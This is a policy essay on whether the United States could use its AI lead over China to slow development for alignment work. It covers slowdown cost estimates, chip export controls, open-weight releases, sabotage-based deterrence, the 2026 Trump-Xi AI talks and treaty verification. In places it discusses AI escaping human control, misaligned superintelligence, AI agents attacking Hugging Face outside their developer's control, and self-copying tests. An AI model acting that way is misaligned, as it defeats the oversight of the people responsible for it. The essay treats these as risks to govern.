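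| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
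| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and the company can use the results when pretraining starts in January. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. All these estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

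In the lead arithmetic, the six-week training delay therefore makes d about a tenth of a month, not a month and a half. Anthropic gives up almost none of its lead over China, but it also gains almost no time before dangerous capabilities arrive. It could still use the six weeks to make the next model better aligned. Better security also protects the lead against theft.

A 60-day wait would shorten the lead much more. If every American company adopted it and no Chinese company did, it would use up about half of an eight-month lead and more than all of a three-month one.

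Critics disagree about whether Amodei's September plan would slow AI too much or too little. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) criticizes the plan for helping China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the proposed slowdown hopelessly small. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who must stop, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. If AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous level, a 14-day slowdown for each would total 84 days.

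Lifland objects to the order of the steps. He and his colleagues think that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any American lead. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. They would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. That fallback is close to Amodei's plan. The main disagreement is over how hard alignment is, because a lead of several months would be useful if the problem needed only one more year of work, but nearly irrelevant if it needed ten.

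In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions. He is more critical of Anthropic's reason for staying at the front, that a leading company can get others to adopt better safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate, so getting others to copy them would do little to make up for a faster race.

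### What safety rules cost

Ordinary safety rules use up much less of a lead than a slowdown. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated their cost in November 2025 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic abilities:

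1. Two non-profits that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work.
2. Training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
3. People at AI companies told him that paperwork, staff and delays would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 per cent in total.
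4. The next round of rules might add another 1 per cent.

Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he considers worth a lead of one to two years. If training in the United States becomes 2 per cent more expensive, the advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8. This shortens the lead by less than 1 per cent, or three to six days.

One objection is that the lead is shorter than Alexander assumed. Measured gaps in 2026 were mostly four to eight months, partly because Chinese developers learn from American ones. The shorter lead weakens his account of American dominance but not his conclusion, since 2 per cent of extra cost would then use up only a day or two of the lead.

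Another objection is that later rules could be stricter. Alexander accepts that ten rules, each adding 10 per cent to the cost of training, could change the outcome of a close race. Together they would make training 2.6 times as expensive and use up about 41 per cent of a tenfold advantage.

His estimate also doesn't cover pacing. If a rule makes a company wait 60 days, a large budget can't recover the time. The estimate is a good answer to people who say that publishing a safety policy will give China the lead, but it doesn't show that the United States could slow down for long and stay ahead.

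Alexander suspects that some safety rules would help America stay ahead. Rules on protecting model weights make them harder for foreign spies to steal, and chips that report their location would help officials catch smugglers. A small rule now might also prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident. He thinks China is more likely to win in applications, such as factories and drones, where broad rules on algorithmic discrimination could slow American adoption. But rules about superintelligence barely affect a school or hospital that uses AI.

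### Export controls as a source of time

Chip controls could extend the lead by slowing the follower. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as saying that such measures could significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

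Alexander reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026 under different policies. The last two columns of the table below convert the ratios between the countries' additions into months. One uses his assumption that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and the other uses the gap of four to eight months that evaluators measured in 2026. Both conversions assume that the ratio lasts and that every doubling of it is worth the same amount of time.

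| Policy | American additions relative to Chinese ones | Lead by Alexander's conversion | Lead by the measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls without smuggling | 31 times | 18 to 36 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Controls with the usual smuggling | 10 times | 12 to 24 months | 4 to 8 months |
| Sales of advanced chips allowed | About 2 times | 4 to 7 months | 1 to 2 months |

The conversions are rough, but they show why people who want time for alignment often care more about chips than about regulation. Selling advanced chips would use up about 70 per cent of a tenfold lead, whereas regulation that adds 2 per cent to training costs, which is Alexander's figure, would use up less than 1 per cent.

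However, controls only create the opportunity to slow down. If American companies used a longer lead to build superintelligence sooner, or just to earn more, the controls would have done nothing for alignment.

The controls may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by saying that pacing AI worldwide will need China's cooperation while asking for measures to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. A commercial motive makes Amodei's argument easier to dismiss in China, as Liu Shengyu's essay and the reactions to it showed, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He would use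 the threat of trade restrictions to get a mutual deal, so Washington would have to be willing to lift them.

Opponents add that controls push China to make its own chips. Alexander replies that China wants self-reliance anyway and would use imported chips while it developed its own. He also rejects the claim that scarcity makes Chinese researchers more inventive, arguing that their models don't use computing power more efficiently than American ones. Another argument for selling chips is that a very large American lead could move chip-making from roughly fifth to first among China's national priorities. Alexander dismisses this as too clever, because it means keeping the lead small now to make it larger later.

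How much China's self-reliance in chips matters depends on when superintelligence arrives. Alexander expects China to need about a decade to catch up in chips, and Chinese contacts of Graylin and colleagues thought domestic lithography machines were about five years away. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, and if they are right, Chinese factories will come too late to affect the outcome. If superintelligence doesn't arrive until the late 2030s, China may no longer need American technology by then, and the export controls could leave Washington with less influence over it. The controls damage relations immediately, and a short timeline leaves less time to repair that damage.

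### Open weights as a limit

The plan also assumes that the leader can decide who uses dangerous capabilities. If a Chinese company publishes a similar model several months later, withholding the American one only gives defenders some time to prepare. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match the general capability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview eight to eleven months after selected organisations got access to it. Defenders would have that long to find and fix flaws in their software before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

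A few months of warning helps against hacking, because security flaws fixed in that time stay fixed. It helps less against loss of control. It would be enough only if researchers found an alignment method in that time and the developers of the open model then used it.

Slowing down also shortens the time before open-weight developers catch up. If the leaders have an eight-month lead and use six months of it, a model equal to theirs could be available for download two months later. If they use more than their whole lead, the most capable model in the world could be an open-weight one, which nobody can monitor or recall. A pacing plan that leaves out open-weight developers could therefore make the most capable models harder to control than they are now.

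In July 2026, staff at ChinaTalk described three possible futures for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos, in *China's Mythos Moment*. They invented a model called GLM 6 for the purpose:

- **Open release.** Zhipu publishes the weights as usual. Foreign companies adopt the model because it is cheap and excellent, but hackers can use it too, including against China. Beijing leaves it alone and introduces stricter licensing for later models.
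- **Limited access.** Ministries and state companies use the model first to repair their own systems, while intelligence officers use it to find flaws abroad. Officials then keep evaluating it because nobody wants to take the blame for releasing it. The public eventually gets a weakened version.
- **Secrecy.** The state takes the full model for its own hacking operations, directs other companies' computing power to Zhipu and lets the public have only a weakened version.

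Jordan Schneider gave limited access a 65 per cent chance. Two colleagues gave it 45 per cent each, and one of them thought open release was equally likely. Irene Zhang thought secrecy was most likely, at 45 per cent, because China has a long history of secret strategic projects and a model is easier to hide than a mine or factory.

Their arguments cover the benefits and risks of open release that Beijing has to weigh. Open release brings foreign customers, prestige and influence over global technology, and it undercuts Western companies' prices. The heads of several leading Chinese developers also believe in it, and Xi had just praised openness at the Shanghai conference. But Chinese state companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity, and the security services do not want dissidents to have the hacking tools they use themselves. Schneider notes that the benefits of openness are spread widely,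 while the harm falls on a powerful and nervous part of the state. Developers also need money for research, and closed models are easier to charge for.

Events since July fall between the first two scenarios. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing it, while Alibaba kept its new flagship closed. Open releases continued after China introduced new export controls on AI in October, with Tencent publishing the weights of Hy4 the following month.

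If Chinese developers kept their best models secret, defenders outside China would have more time before criminals got the same tools, but the size of the US lead would be harder to measure. Outsiders know roughly how far behind Chinese developers are because they can test their models. They couldn't test a model used only inside government ministries, and ChinaTalk says nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's total computing power to use instead. The US government would then no longer know how many months of its lead it could safely give up.

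### Whether it matters who leads

An aligned superintelligence would do what its owner wanted, so it would matter a great deal who owned it. A misaligned one would obey neither the United States nor China, so the question for alignment is whether China would take more or less care than the United States if it were ahead.

So far, at least the best American companies have a stronger safety record than Chinese ones. Most research on misaligned superintelligence has come from Western countries, and Chinese companies get lower grades for existential safety than Anthropic and OpenAI. Part of the difference may just reflect the West's overall lead in AI, in which case it would shrink if China moved ahead.

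A stronger argument is that the United States has a better chance than China of gaining a lead long enough to leave time for safety work. The United States is ahead now, so China could take first place only after a close contest, and its lead would probably be narrow. Both sides would then be rushing at the most dangerous moment. Even with a longer lead, the United States may not use the extra time for safety.

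However, a Chinese lead could help alignment, because the government would probably have merged the main developers into a single project by then, and they would no longer have to race one another. But a state project might silence employees who reported problems, and outsiders would see less of its work. On balance, a Chinese lead probably means less effort on alignment, mainly because it implies a closer race.

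People who prefer an American lead are often also thinking about what happens after alignment succeeds. They argue that an open society is more likely to notice and correct its moral mistakes, while a one-party state could make its mistakes permanent. Others reply that Western democracy might not survive the arrival of superintelligence, and that both outcomes are so risky that avoiding a rush matters more than which country leads.

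Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's argument, which warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when it turns to China, that the same systems will serve whichever state builds them. Amodei could answer that both dangers are real and that either is reason enough to want China behind. But if control is likely to fail, building the systems first protects nobody, which weakens the case for racing. Bauschard also asks what a lead in AI consists of, since producing drones takes factories, minerals and engineers as well as a better model.

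### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Plans to stay ahead assume that rivals will let the leading country finish building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would try to stop it. If one country came close, the others would expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the superintelligence and harm everyone. Both prospects give them a reason to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks on training runs or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres.

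If every government knows that rivals would sabotage an open bid for superintelligence, none should make one. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. It could give both the United States and China time for alignment work without either having to be ahead.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses:

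- **Detection.** Satellites can count missile silos, but much of the progress in AI happens in software. A country might not know that its rival was close until it was too late to act.
- **The line to defend.** A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves with every new model. If governments can't say which step would trigger sabotage, a rival may cross the line by accident or test it a little at a time.
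- **Lasting effect.** Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the weights elsewhere or what researchers have learned, so an attacker might have to strike repeatedly.
- **Credibility.** Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. A government that doubts superintelligence is near would hardly take that risk, and Beijing has given little sign of believing that it is.

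Threats of sabotage could also drive developers to hide and disperse their data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

Even without an agreed doctrine, a large lead might provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. China could see a lead that Washington considers a safety margin as a reason to act before it is too late, whereas a country that is close behind can still hope to catch up peacefully. But a large lead could also deter an attack, because a country that is far behind may judge it hopeless. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so a longer lead isn't necessarily safer.

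## Agreements between the United States and China on advanced AI

A lead of a few months can pay for a slowdown of a few months. Anything longer would need China to slow down too, and many people in American AI think it never will. Thompson often hears this argument:

1. The United States must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't.
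4. So the United States can't slow down.

Thompson adds that people who defend American strategy this way often begin by admitting that they are not China experts.

Whether the United States must slow AI development at all depends on how hard alignment is and how soon superintelligence arrives. Nobody has a reliable way to align a system more capable than people, which is a good reason to want more time. President Trump does not accept this reason, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

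### Whether the United States could slow down alone

The second claim is true only of long slowdowns. It also assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace while the Americans slowed. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, and a follower that progresses partly by copying has less to copy when the leader slows down.

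The earlier simple model of how copying affects the gap illustrates how much this could matter. With the same invented figures, the leader starts 7 points ahead on Epoch AI's index. The follower gains 7 points a year from its own research, plus 1 point a year from copying for every point it is behind. The table compares this follower with one that always gains 14 points a year.

| Leader's new speed (points a year) | Lead after a year, follower keeps its pace | Lead after a year, follower relies partly on copying |
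|---|---|---|
| 14 (no slowdown) | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 0 (full pause) | −7 | −2.1 |

In this example, the leader can work at half speed for a year and still be ahead. Even if the leader stops completely, the follower needs about eight months to catch up instead of six. A real follower would do somewhat better than the one in the model, because it could spend the first months copying American methods it had not yet adopted.

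The second claim also depends on how bad it would be to fall behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real. But he doubts that crossing some threshold of superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no other country could resist it. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities, and nuclear specialists find this very hard to believe. If they are right, losing first place for a few months would be damaging but not fatal. Their experience is with existing weapons, though, and may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do.

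The third claim, that China won't slow down, is a prediction about how Beijing would respond to an offer Washington has not made. The public record from 2026 shows what the two governments did discuss.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The two sides announced new channels for consultation, but specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising these channels were. Trump and Xi also discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In July Xi spoke at the Shanghai AI conference about keeping AI safe and controllable.

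Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, U.S. and Chinese officials held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the first AI dialogue between the two countries. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

On the morning of the summit, 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" he added, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Xi did not repeat this, and said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026).

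Both governments published the results two days later. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times article *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the same two measures in nearly the same words, as the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

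The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The new name comes from Trump, who thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and it refers to all AI. The Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore not evidence that either government is negotiating about systems far better than the best humans.

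Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

### Shenzhen and afterwards

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected that before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the two sides would share their methods for testing advanced models. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, including those on renting computing power abroad.

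Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and repeated his call for human control. Xinhua also reports that Trump listed "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy as an area for more cooperation.

Bessent described the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At one point in the interview he said this covered "any military decisions", and at another only "major" operations. A rule limited to major operations would leave out most drones, but it would still go further than the November 2024 agreement between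 Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions.

BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview describes such an agreement, unless the phrase refers to the understanding on military decisions. Trump said that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). At the same summit he opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he would accept a bilateral deal but not an international regulator, which is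 roughly the distinction Kratsios made in September.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent expected it in November | Not in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Only a general call for human control |
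| Limits on training, or a slower pace | Nothing | Nothing |

Neither government's account of the talks includes limits on training, so Trump was partly right that the two had the same position. Xi speaks more warmly about safety, but China's list of results includes no limits missing from the American list. By early December, the talks had produced no further public results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

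### Why neither government wants to slow down

China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media described them as an attempt to preserve American hegemony. The best-known of these calls came from Amodei, who also wants to restrict China's access to chips. Beijing has therefore mostly been responding to a proposal that would slow China more than the United States.

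The charge of hegemony is fair to only some slowdowns. Suppose again that American developers are 7 points ahead and both sides gain 14 points a year. If a rule stopped anyone from going beyond today's best American model, Chinese developers would catch up in six months. If a rule instead made both sides work at half speed, the lead would stay at 7 points but would represent a year of progress instead of six months. Beijing has good reason to call the second rule an attempt to keep it behind, and Washington would object to the first because it gives up the lead. A rule that both could accept would probably have to let China catch up at least partway.

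Several people in China want cooperation. Fudan University (2026), in a text on the May summit, calls the long-term prospects for working with the United States on AI "promising". Zeng Yi has said he would accept somewhat slower progress for the sake of safety. Any Chinese promise to slow down would require something like Zhou Hui's proposed legal power to suspend dangerous AI projects.

None of them speaks for the government, but its position may be less fixed than the foreign ministry's language suggests. Sheehan says that people in the United States judge every incident and every solved mathematics problem by whether it means AGI is close, while China's leaders look at new evidence without having concluded that AGI is close. If those leaders have not decided what they think about superintelligence, they could still become alarmed by it.

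Trump's refusal has been more explicit. He argues for unrestricted development to keep America's edge, and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety within days of the September summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could use these statements to make the argument Thompson hears, with the countries reversed: China can't slow down unless the United States does, and the United States won't.

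### What inspectors would have to check

If both governments changed their minds, each would still need to know that the other was complying. The usual proposal is to limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, because large runs need large numbers of chips and chips are physical objects. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. With its share of the cooling and other equipment, it draws about 1.5 kilowatts. On those assumptions, a run that lasts 100 days needs the following:

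| Operations in the run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 4 × 10²⁴ (Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1) | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 43 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 430 megawatts |

Inspectors would have to do roughly this:

1. **Count the chips.** Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so each country could declare its stock and inspectors could compare it with the factories' output.
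2. **Find the data centres.** Satellites can spot a new site that draws hundreds of megawatts, and so can anyone with records from the power grid. They would miss 1,200 chips in an ordinary office building.
3. **Check what the chips are doing.** From outside, a data centre that is training a new model can look much like one that is answering customers.

Counting chips would have been easier if it had started earlier. SemiAnalysis thinks 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips have reached China despite export controls. That would be about a million H100s, enough for three of the largest training runs in the table at once if they were all in one place. American officials tried to track these chips and failed. China's own chips are even harder for outsiders to count.

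Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes the best-developed answer to the third problem. Each chip would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a full log of every training run, including its data, code and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer to show which run they came from. They would then repeat a small piece of that run to check that it produced those weights. A developer that hid a large run would have thousands of chips with fingerprints it couldn't explain. The method would need new software on the chips and inspectors with the right to enter data centres, neither of which was part of what Trump and Xi announced in 2026.

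For now, governments can estimate how many chips factories make, find the largest data centres and test the models that developers release. That would probably be enough to detect a country building a huge undeclared data centre, but it would not show whether the declared ones were complying with a limit.

### A draft treaty and what would escape it

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored site.

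At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so someone cheating with one such group could do little harm. But a hundred such groups, linked over the internet, could reach it in 18 days. Training across distant sites is slower and more awkward than training in one building, but developers would have a strong reason to get better at it.

A limit on large training runs would also miss several kinds of progress. Researchers could look for more efficient methods in small experiments or on paper. If they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, then after two years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, more than twice what DeepSeek needed for R1. The limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year to hold ability at the same level. It also wouldn't cover running existing models,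 so thousands of copies of a capable model could do AI research during the slowdown. Anyone could start from weights that are already public, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which no treaty can recall.

The institute also proposes banning research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count chips, so detecting banned research would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. The institute concedes that new AI methods could weaken the treaty and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

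Critics also object that China's internet regulator, industry ministry and leading state laboratories all answer to the Communist Party. If the Party wanted a secret project, none of them could refuse to certify that no such project existed, and a Chinese journalist or judge who discovered it could not say so publicly. An employee of an American company has a better chance of exposing a violation, so cheating is riskier for the United States than for China.

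This is a strong objection to a treaty in which each country inspects itself, but arms control has rarely worked that way. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory for years and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah, so neither country had to trust the other's regulators. For AI, the difficulty would be getting both countries to admit foreign inspectors, because data centres hold model weights worth stealing and may have armies among their customers. Kratsios's remarks about global control suggest that the United States would object to inspectors as firmly as China would.

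### Smaller steps

Some joint measures require far less trust than a limit on training would. They would not delay any training runs, but they could reduce other dangers or make such a limit easier to negotiate later.

| Measure | State in early December 2026 | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and an emergency contact | Agreed | Prevent an AI accident from looking like an attack | "Incident" has no definition |
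| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Help each side notice dangerous abilities | Each may hold back its best tests |
| Shared tests | Not agreed | Give both sides the same measure of danger | Developers can train for known tests |
| Exchange of safety methods | Researchers already publish many | Make rivals' systems safer | Few methods exist for superintelligence |

The incident channel is the most useful of these in the short term. Hugging Face waited up to a week to learn that the agents that attacked it in July were OpenAI's. If those agents had broken into a Chinese bank during a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing might have believed for up to a week that the United States had attacked it.

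Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. A useful definition would at least cover an AI agent operating on other people's computers outside its developer's control. The company responsible would also have to tell its own government quickly, and someone in the other government would have to answer when contacted. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September agreement on AI came with a promise to finish a memorandum on military crisis communication, which suggests that both sides are aware of the problem.

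Shared tests would matter most for a later slowdown in AI development. A rule such as "stop when a model can copy itself" means little while even Chinese testers disagree among themselves about what counts as copying. The two governments could agree on how to run such a test and keep the tasks secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. Tests for hacking or biological weapons are more sensitive, because a good test also shows how to get the dangerous skill out of a model.

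Safety methods can spread between the two countries without a treaty. According to Chorzempa, Chinese labs expect to rely on American labs' work on alignment and security. If so, an American developer that publishes a good alignment method also makes Chinese systems safer, with little extra effort. This reliance is a concern if superintelligence arrives before anyone has a method that works, because Chinese developers would then have nothing to copy and little research of their own.

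### The comparison with climate policy

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at Brookings, compares a possible change of mind in China about AI with the country's turn on climate policy. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, Chinese negotiators resisted binding targets and foreign checks on China's emissions, and many in China saw Western climate demands as a way to hold back its growth. Five years later, Xi and President Obama announced targets together, and in 2020 Xi promised that China would be carbon neutral before 2060.

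China's record on climate change is good evidence against the flat claim that it won't slow down AI development. The Chinese government once rejected climate change as a Western pretext, in much the same language it now uses about AI, and later made its own promises. It kept them after Trump took the United States out of the Paris agreement, so its policy did not simply mirror US policy.

China's leaders had reasons to change their climate policy that don't apply to AI. Smog had made people in Beijing ill and angry, and burning less coal reduced both smog and carbon emissions. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars became industries in which China could lead the world. Slowing frontier AI would create no comparable industry, except perhaps in tests and safeguards. The climate targets also allowed China's emissions to keep growing for years, whereas a limit on training would stop something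 developers want to do now. No instrument can measure a country's progress in AI research the way satellites can measure much of what it burns.

The biggest difference between the climate and AI cases is how much time there is. Beijing promised carbon neutrality eleven years after the Copenhagen climate summit, while forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. The Party press responded quickly to the July attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that an accident could change Beijing's position much faster.
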